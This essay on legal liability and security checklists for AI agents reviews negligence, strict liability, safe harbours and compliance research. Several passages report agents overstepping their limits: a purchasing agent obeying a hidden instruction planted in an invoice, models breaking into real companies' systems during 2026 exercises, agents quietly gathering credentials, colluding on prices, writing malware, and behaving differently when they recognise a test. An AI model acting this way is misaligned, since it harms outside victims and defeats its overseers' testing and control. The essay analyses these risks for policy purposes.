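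Uncertainty about *P* does not automatically favour the defendant. If an expert thinks that 1 per cent and 9 per cent are equally likely, the average is 5 per cent and the expected loss is still $100,000. But the client has the burden of proof, and the jury could accept another expert's average. Custom and published lists are therefore likely to matter more than arithmetic in early cases. If most comparable services require human approval, the jury can infer, without choosing a value for *P*, that people who knew the business thought the check was worth its cost.

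Better estimates may come from test results and insurers' claims records. An expert can split *P* into the chance that a malicious invoice reaches the agent and the chance that the agent obeys it. If half of such services receive one in a year and the agent obeys one in ten, *P* is 5 per cent. Testing can help estimate how often the agent obeys, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

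### Whether negligence is the right rule

Even a careful company will sometimes cause harm. If the purchasing service had paid for a check that stops 70 per cent of frauds, a 1.5 per cent yearly risk would remain, with an expected loss of $30,000. Under negligence law, the client would bear that loss because the service would have taken reasonable care. Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders, developers and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework for the harm.

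Every activity, including driving, leaves some risk after reasonable care, and the law usually accepts this. Hawthorne's question matters more for agents if the remaining risk is large, or if victims cannot protect themselves or buy insurance. Prompt injection is a better example of this problem than the incidents at Anthropic, because no known measure reliably stops it, while Anthropic says ordinary isolation would have prevented the incidents.

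Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm its agents cause even if it took reasonable care. Porcaro would apply the existing doctrine on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, argues that the rule would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. Courts would also not have to estimate *P*. The service would still buy the 70 per cent check, which costs $60,000 and saves $70,000, but it would also bear the remaining $30,000. Following a voluntary framework would be no defence, although insurers and customers might still require it.

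The existing doctrine may not cover as much as Porcaro wants. Under section 20 of the third *Restatement of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Stolen data and false payments are not physical harm, and businesses already use agents widely. A court could more easily apply the doctrine to tests of dangerous models than to a purchasing agent, though a developer would argue that proper isolation makes the risk from tests small. Legislatures could write a broader rule, as the European Union has done for defective software, but that rule also excludes purely financial loss.

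A "reasonable agent" standard would judge the agent's conduct instead of the company's precautions. The law professor Ryan Abbott made an early argument of this kind in 2018, proposing that courts compare a computer that replaces a person with a reasonable person doing the same task. Anthropic acknowledged that a human participant would probably have realised that one of the 2026 exercises had gone beyond a simulation, so Claude fell short of a human standard. If courts compared agents with other agents instead, the standard would change with each new model. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did better, but that does not make their conduct reasonable.

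Such a standard would help victims who cannot find out which precaution a company omitted. It would also make security frameworks less important, because a plaintiff could win by showing what the agent did. Ramakrishnan's proposals about AI that behaves like a human wrongdoer would have a similar effect.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies gaps in liability that are especially serious for model developers. The purchasing case suggests how one could arise. The client can sue the service, but if the underlying model followed the hidden instruction too readily, its developer may be partly at fault. The service probably accepted terms that limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. The client did not accept those terms, but its negligence claim against the developer would often fail because the two have no contract and the client's loss is purely financial. AB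 316 would not help with either obstacle.

These gaps matter more because the White House prefers to rely on lawsuits rather than new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this preference, and also that Congress is drafting bills and that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

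## Does meeting a checklist displace attention to new risks?

Rewarding companies for meeting a security checklist can lead them to neglect risks that the checklist omits, an effect usually called crowding out. The size of the effect depends largely on the reward. A company that gains complete legal protection by following a checklist has much less reason to look beyond it than one that can only present its compliance to a jury as evidence. Studies of hospitals and card payments give this concern some support, but they did not directly measure effort on unlisted risks, and no study appears to have tested for the effect in companies that run AI agents.

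### A model of the company's choice

Suppose a company spends *x* on listed measures and *y* on risks that the list leaves out. *P*(*x*, *y*) is the yearly probability of a harmful incident, which falls as either kind of spending rises, and *L* is what the company would have to pay the victims. If the company cares only about money, it chooses *x* and *y* to minimise

*x* + *y* + *P*(*x*, *y*) × *L*.

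This expression extends Hand's formula to two kinds of spending at once.

Imagine a company whose agents manage customers' accounts. The listed measures, such as short-lived credentials, cost $40,000 a year. Testing how the agents behave together costs another $30,000 and is not on the list. An incident would cost customers $1 million. Without either precaution the yearly chance of an incident is 20 per cent. The listed measures reduce it by 10 percentage points and the testing by 6. The dollar figures below add the company's spending to the amount it can expect to pay victims each year, under three legal rules:

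| Company's choice | Chance of an incident | Company pays for all harm | Full safe harbour | List is only evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Listed measures only | 10% | $140,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Testing only | 14% | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Both | 4% | $110,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

A company that has to pay for all harm adopts the listed measures and also does the testing, because that is cheapest overall. Under a full safe harbour, a company that has adopted the listed measures owes victims nothing, so *L* is zero and testing only adds to its costs. It therefore skips the testing, although spending another $30,000 would have cut its customers' expected losses by $60,000 a year.

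The last column assumes that a company always loses in court if it skipped the listed measures, always wins if it took them and also did the additional testing, and loses 60 per cent of the time if it did only what was on the list. In that last case, the plaintiff would argue that $30,000 of testing would have prevented $60,000 of expected harm, so skipping it was careless. Under these assumptions, the company is better off taking the listed measures and doing the testing.

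That result depends on the 60 per cent figure. If victims won fewer than 30 per cent of such cases, the company would save money by skipping the testing, just as it would under a safe harbour. So if a checklist is treated as evidence, companies still have a reason to look beyond it only if plaintiffs have a realistic chance of proving that a careful company would have done more. That chance may be small for a very new risk, because the defendant can say that nobody in the industry had foreseen it.

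Actual safe harbours are also only partial. Ohio's, for example, does not cover contract claims. And a company usually suffers losses of its own after an incident, such as lost customers and interrupted work. In the example, the testing would pay for itself even under a full safe harbour if these losses exceeded $500,000 per incident ($30,000 divided by 0.06).

### Competition for the same staff

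Work on a checklist can also take up time that people would have spent on other work. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employer can measure how well a worker does one task but not another. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the other, and the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

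Security measures on a checklist resemble the measured task in the model. An engineer who spends a week collecting evidence for an auditor cannot spend that week studying a new kind of attack. But in the model, rewarding one task does not draw effort away from the other if the two tasks help each other. A company may need an inventory of its agents to get a certificate, and that inventory also makes it easier to study how the agents interact.

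The comparison with courts is imperfect because, after an accident, a court can hear evidence about a precaution that no checklist mentioned and decide whether a careful company would have taken it. A full safe harbour removes that advantage. Connecticut and Texas keep most of it because their laws still allow ordinary compensation.

Spending less on unlisted risks is sometimes reasonable. For example, a company can spend less on predicting what an agent might do if narrow permissions already prevent the agent from doing serious damage.

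### What perfect compliance leaves out

Displaced attention matters only if serious risks remain after a company has done everything on the checklist. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such risks in three American standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting tax records, the payment card standard PCI DSS, and a standard for computers that control the electric grid. Six researchers with digital security experience shared the line-by-line reading, assuming that an organisation followed each standard exactly and did nothing else.

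The researchers found 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax rules, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid standard. Four outside experts then reviewed 49 of these, including all those the researchers had rated most serious in PCI DSS and the grid standard. The experts had seen 36 of the problems in practice, thought 10 plausible and rejected 3. But the electric grid expert, who had helped write the grid's standards, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, explaining that other standards in the same series covered some of the gaps.

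Many of the problems were instructions too vague or incomplete to produce good security. PCI DSS, for instance, set no deadline for repairing flaws found by a penetration test. Two of its rules also required additional audit checks only if a company used certain controls, such as automated monitoring, so a company worried about failing a check could leave the control out. The researchers rated the danger from these two rules as low.

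The grid expert described a stronger incentive of the same kind. The grid's standards body fined power companies even for violations they found and reported themselves, so a company that looked for problems beyond the required checks might find more violations and pay more fines. In the model's terms, extra spending on *y* could increase what the company expected to pay. The expert thought this encouraged minimum effort and discouraged companies from sharing what they had learned.

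Preparing for audits also took up much of skilled staff's time. New York City's cyber agency told the researchers that one inspection under the tax rules occupied its compliance team and several technicians for about four months. Power companies often spent a year preparing for their audits. This is the competition for staff that Holmström and Milgrom's model describes, but Stevens and colleagues did not measure what these staff would otherwise have done.

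New York's agency did more than the tax rules' checklist required. A board reviewed every request to change its systems, and an automatic tool raised an alert when a new device joined the network. Both measures reduced dangers that the researchers had identified.

A later survey suggests such extra work is common. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) questioned 40 security professionals in American organisations subject to compliance standards. Of these, 37 said their organisations had gone beyond what they believed the standards required, and only 10 thought compliance was enough for basic security. The extra measures included multi-factor authentication and active searches for intruders.

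These answers are evidence against the model's most extreme prediction, that companies spend nothing on *y*, but they don't show whether the organisations would have done even more without the standards. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on people's descriptions of their own employers. Organisations also often added measures only after an incident, which is late for dealing with a new risk.

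The effect may vary by company. For a master's dissertation, *Factors Influencing the Adoption of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, Noonan (2015) conducted interviews about PCI DSS in Ireland and found that firms with a strong security culture applied the standard across all their systems, while firms with a weaker one did the minimum. If that holds more widely, a safe harbour would reduce extra effort most among firms that already make little.

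### When a certificate does not prove the listed work

Breaches at certified companies may mean that nobody checked the listed measures properly, though some people take them as proof that checklists distract from real security. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested this possibility by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They then had six commercial services scan it for compliance with PCI DSS. Most online merchants depend on such scans and on self-assessment questionnaires, because card companies require on-site audits only of larger merchants.

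The best scanning service found 21 of the 29 detectable flaws, and the worst found 7. The researchers then repaired only what each service required to certify the shop, and the certified versions still had between 7 and 25 detectable flaws. None of the services found the two SQL injection flaws, although PCI DSS covers that attack.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran a cautious scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. These results are strong evidence of poor checking but not of crowding out, because the flaws were on the list. A company that can get the certificate without doing the listed work has less reason to spend money on that work, let alone on risks outside the list.

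The allegations made in 2026 against Delve, a compliance start-up, do not help to settle the question either, because they are not findings. Even proof that a company got a certificate on false evidence would address only whether it did the listed work, not whether that work drew attention from other risks.

### Evidence from hospitals

The closest real-world test of a safe harbour for adopting a listed measure comes from American data breach laws. Many states required organisations to tell people when their data had been exposed but exempted encrypted data, so an organisation could avoid an embarrassing announcement by adopting one technology. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008 to see whether those that used encryption had fewer publicised breaches.

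After allowing for differences in size, finances and computer systems, Miller and Tucker found that encryption was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of a publicised breach. This is substantial, since the average chance was 1.9 per cent. The increase was in breaches caused by fraud and lost equipment, with no clear increase in thefts.

One explanation is that hospitals with more valuable data were more likely both to buy encryption and to suffer a breach. But the association remained when Miller and Tucker used the state exceptions, which gave some hospitals an additional reason to encrypt that was unrelated to their own data. They suggest that hospitals may have become less careful about which employees could see patient records, and employees less careful with laptops, because they thought encryption had solved the problem. In 2006, for example,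 a thief stole a laptop containing 28,400 patients' records from a nurse's car. The records were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop.

This is what crowding out would look like, but Miller and Tucker call their explanation speculative. They had no measure of how carefully hospitals controlled access before and after adopting encryption. The survey they used asked only whether a hospital had encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted. Volunteers had collected the breach reports, mainly from the news, and there were very few reports of some kinds of breach.

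In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied a related question, whether security spending works as well when the law pushes organisations to do it. They compared proactive spending, which came before any security failure, with spending that followed one. The sample was 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's summary of the research, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013).

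Proactive spending was associated with fewer failures, but the association was weaker where a law put pressure on hospitals. In one version of the analysis, which measured security controls by their estimated price, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4 per cent lower where there was no such law. Including the estimated effect of a law shrinks that reduction to about 1 per cent.

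Hospitals that act under a mandate may choose security measures that satisfy it rather than ones that address their own risks, which would be a form of crowding out. But the same analysis associates the law itself with far fewer failures. For a hospital with no measured spending, the failure rate under a law was about a fifth of the rate without one. Perhaps each additional dollar did less under a law because the law had already led hospitals to prevent the easier failures.

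Two more studies by the same researchers also had mixed results. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance made no difference to actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. These hospitals may already have been doing what the rules required.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined hospitals that had formally attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. The early rise might mean that managers' focus on outside attackers temporarily drew their attention away from internal risks, or that staff were learning to use new systems.

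### Lists combined with a company's own judgement

A legislature can require specific measures and also make companies assess their own risks. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) examined whether this combination works better than either approach alone. The specific rules in the study were state breach laws, whose exception for encrypted data worked in practice as a requirement to encrypt. The flexible rules were federal rules that require each hospital or bank to write and follow its own security plan.

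Using breach records from 2000 to 2010, Thaw found that organisations subject to both the state laws and the federal rules were substantially better at preventing breaches than those subject to only one. Interviews with security chiefs at large companies suggested that this was because the state laws had made companies rely less on their technical experts, while the federal rules had made them rely more on them. Thaw compares the effect of regulation on companies' priorities to locking the vault and leaving a back window open.

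The comparison was largely between industries that federal rules already covered and those they did not, so other differences between banks and retailers may explain part of the result. George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024) reports later research by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, who found that state breach notification laws had little or no effect on security. Both findings can be true if the laws mainly helped organisations that already had a security plan, but neither proves that they did.

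In the earlier example, a mixed rule would protect the company only if it adopted the listed measures and also dealt sensibly with its own remaining risks. Doing both would then cost $70,000, compared with $140,000 for adopting the list alone, so the company would pay for the testing. Tschider's proposal to divide the duty of care into static and dynamic parts has a similar structure.

Such a rule works only if somebody can tell good risk assessment from paperwork, which is difficult. Thaw, quoted by Choi, observes that professionals and regulators judge security by whether organisations follow certain practices, not by whether those practices work. One reason is that successful defence is hard to measure, since an organisation that had no breach last year may have had excellent security or may have been lucky.

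### Agent risks that the lists treat thinly

Current agent frameworks mention most of the dangers that critics raise, but they offer companies few testable measures against some of them. One such danger is that an agent takes harmful actions nobody told it to take. OWASP's list includes this under "rogue agents", and the October practices from NIST and its partners cover it in detail, though mainly for developers. The 2026 break-ins were partly of this kind, since neither the developers nor any attacker had told the models to enter real companies' systems.

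Mallah (2026) explains in *NIST RFI Response* why ordinary controls may miss an agent that gradually collects data and credentials its work does not require. Mallah wrote the submission for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. If the agent's permissions allow every step, no single action breaks a rule or sets off an alarm. Narrow permissions would limit the damage, but a list of forbidden actions would not detect the pattern. Mallah therefore recommends treating the accumulation as a warning sign and observing agents for long periods under realistic conditions. A brief test with simulated attacks, which an auditor can easily run, is not designed to find this behaviour.

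Other risks arise only when agents interact. Mallah objects that a framework that certifies each agent separately can approve a system that is dangerous as a whole, creating "a false sense of security". For example, if two competing shops use agents to set prices, each agent might learn that cutting its price leads the other to do the same, and both might keep prices high without either shop asking for it. An audit of either agent alone would find no stolen credential, hidden instruction or broken permission.

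Agents built on the same underlying model can also fail together. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected number of failures is 10, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 companies fail at once is practically zero. If they all depend on one flaw in a shared model, that chance is 1 per cent. Auditors who assess each company separately could report the same risk in both cases, but the difference would be enormous for an insurer, or for a country whose hospitals all used the model.

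Mallah's main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a religion, hired people outside the normal channels and created malware. In its own comments to NIST, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade association, argued that recent headlines overstated agents' abilities and that the systems were matching patterns from their training data. It agreed that Moltbook had revealed real technical weaknesses, such as exposed access keys. It also listed interactions among agents as a possible threat, because agents may misread one another's outputs or have no shared way to verify them.

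The disagreement about Moltbook therefore matters less to coverage than it first appears. OWASP's list already includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. Coordination that no one designed is a harder problem. Mallah acknowledges that research on detecting it is at an early stage and that nobody has validated a method. A framework could include the risk, but companies would not yet have a proven measure to adopt.

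The third difficulty is that an agent's abilities change when its developer replaces the underlying model. The agent's permissions and system prompt may stay the same, so much of an audit report would still be accurate. But a more capable model may complete tasks in indirect ways that the people who set the permissions did not anticipate. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and Mallah would not then treat the test results as valid. Newer models did better when Anthropic replayed one of the 2026 incidents, but a company cannot assume that every replacement will.

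These gaps in coverage do not establish that companies following the frameworks pay less attention to the missing risks than they otherwise would. To test that, researchers could attack the agents of certified and uncertified companies with both listed and unlisted methods, before and after the first group is certified. If certified companies improved against listed attacks but got worse against unlisted ones, that would be good evidence that certification displaces attention to unlisted risks.

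Until someone does this, the argument about agents rests on analogy with hospitals and card payments, which could overstate or understate the problem. Encryption was a mature technology that people may have trusted too much. Security staff may be less complacent about agents, because they know that no listed measure reliably stops prompt injection. But many companies are adopting agents before they have anyone who understands the risks, and their managers may rely heavily on a certificate.

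### Whether better lists would help

The strongest argument for checklists is that many companies would otherwise do very little. In the numerical example, suppose the economic loss doctrine prevents customers from suing, so *L* is zero. The company then adopts neither precaution, and the chance of an incident is 20 per cent. A safe harbour would not change this, because the company has no liability to escape. But if large customers refused to buy from it without a certificate, and their business was worth more than $40,000 a year, it would adopt the listed measures and halve the risk. This would not displace spending on unlisted risks, because the company was not spending anything on them. Since many likely agent failures cause purely financial loss, this situation may be common.

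A list could also free experts to work on harder problems, because they would not have to decide again at every company whether to use short-lived credentials or keep records of what agents do. In ordinary security, however, New York's technicians spent months on one inspection that they could not spend on new threats, and Thaw's interviews linked the more specific laws to less reliance on technical staff. A list is more likely to free experts if software can collect most of the audit evidence automatically.

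Frequent revision would shorten how long a new risk stays off the list. The versions of the standards that Stevens and colleagues studied in 2017 and 2018 dated from 2014 and 2016, whereas AIUC revises its agent standard every quarter. Revision also depends on whether the people who maintain a standard listen to outsiders. None of the three standards had an open comment period during the study or a clear way to report a security problem. The researchers tried nine times over three months to reach the tax agency and received only automated replies. The PCI DSS working group was more responsive and adopted one of the researchers' recommendations, extending the standard's protections beyond the part of a network that holds card data.

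Quarterly changes create more work for staff, who have to study each new version and collect new evidence for it. A company may also start to wait for the next revision before thinking about new risks. And even frequent revisions cannot include measures that researchers have not yet invented, such as a reliable way to detect unplanned coordination among agents.

CCIA proposes that government define the safety outcomes it wants and leave the methods to companies. This would avoid some of these problems, because a company would have a reason to deal with any risk that threatened the outcome, whether or not it was on a list. But someone has to measure the outcome, and CCIA itself describes current methods for evaluating agents as in their infancy. A requirement that agents be "safe" would also be about as vague as the order in *LabMD*.
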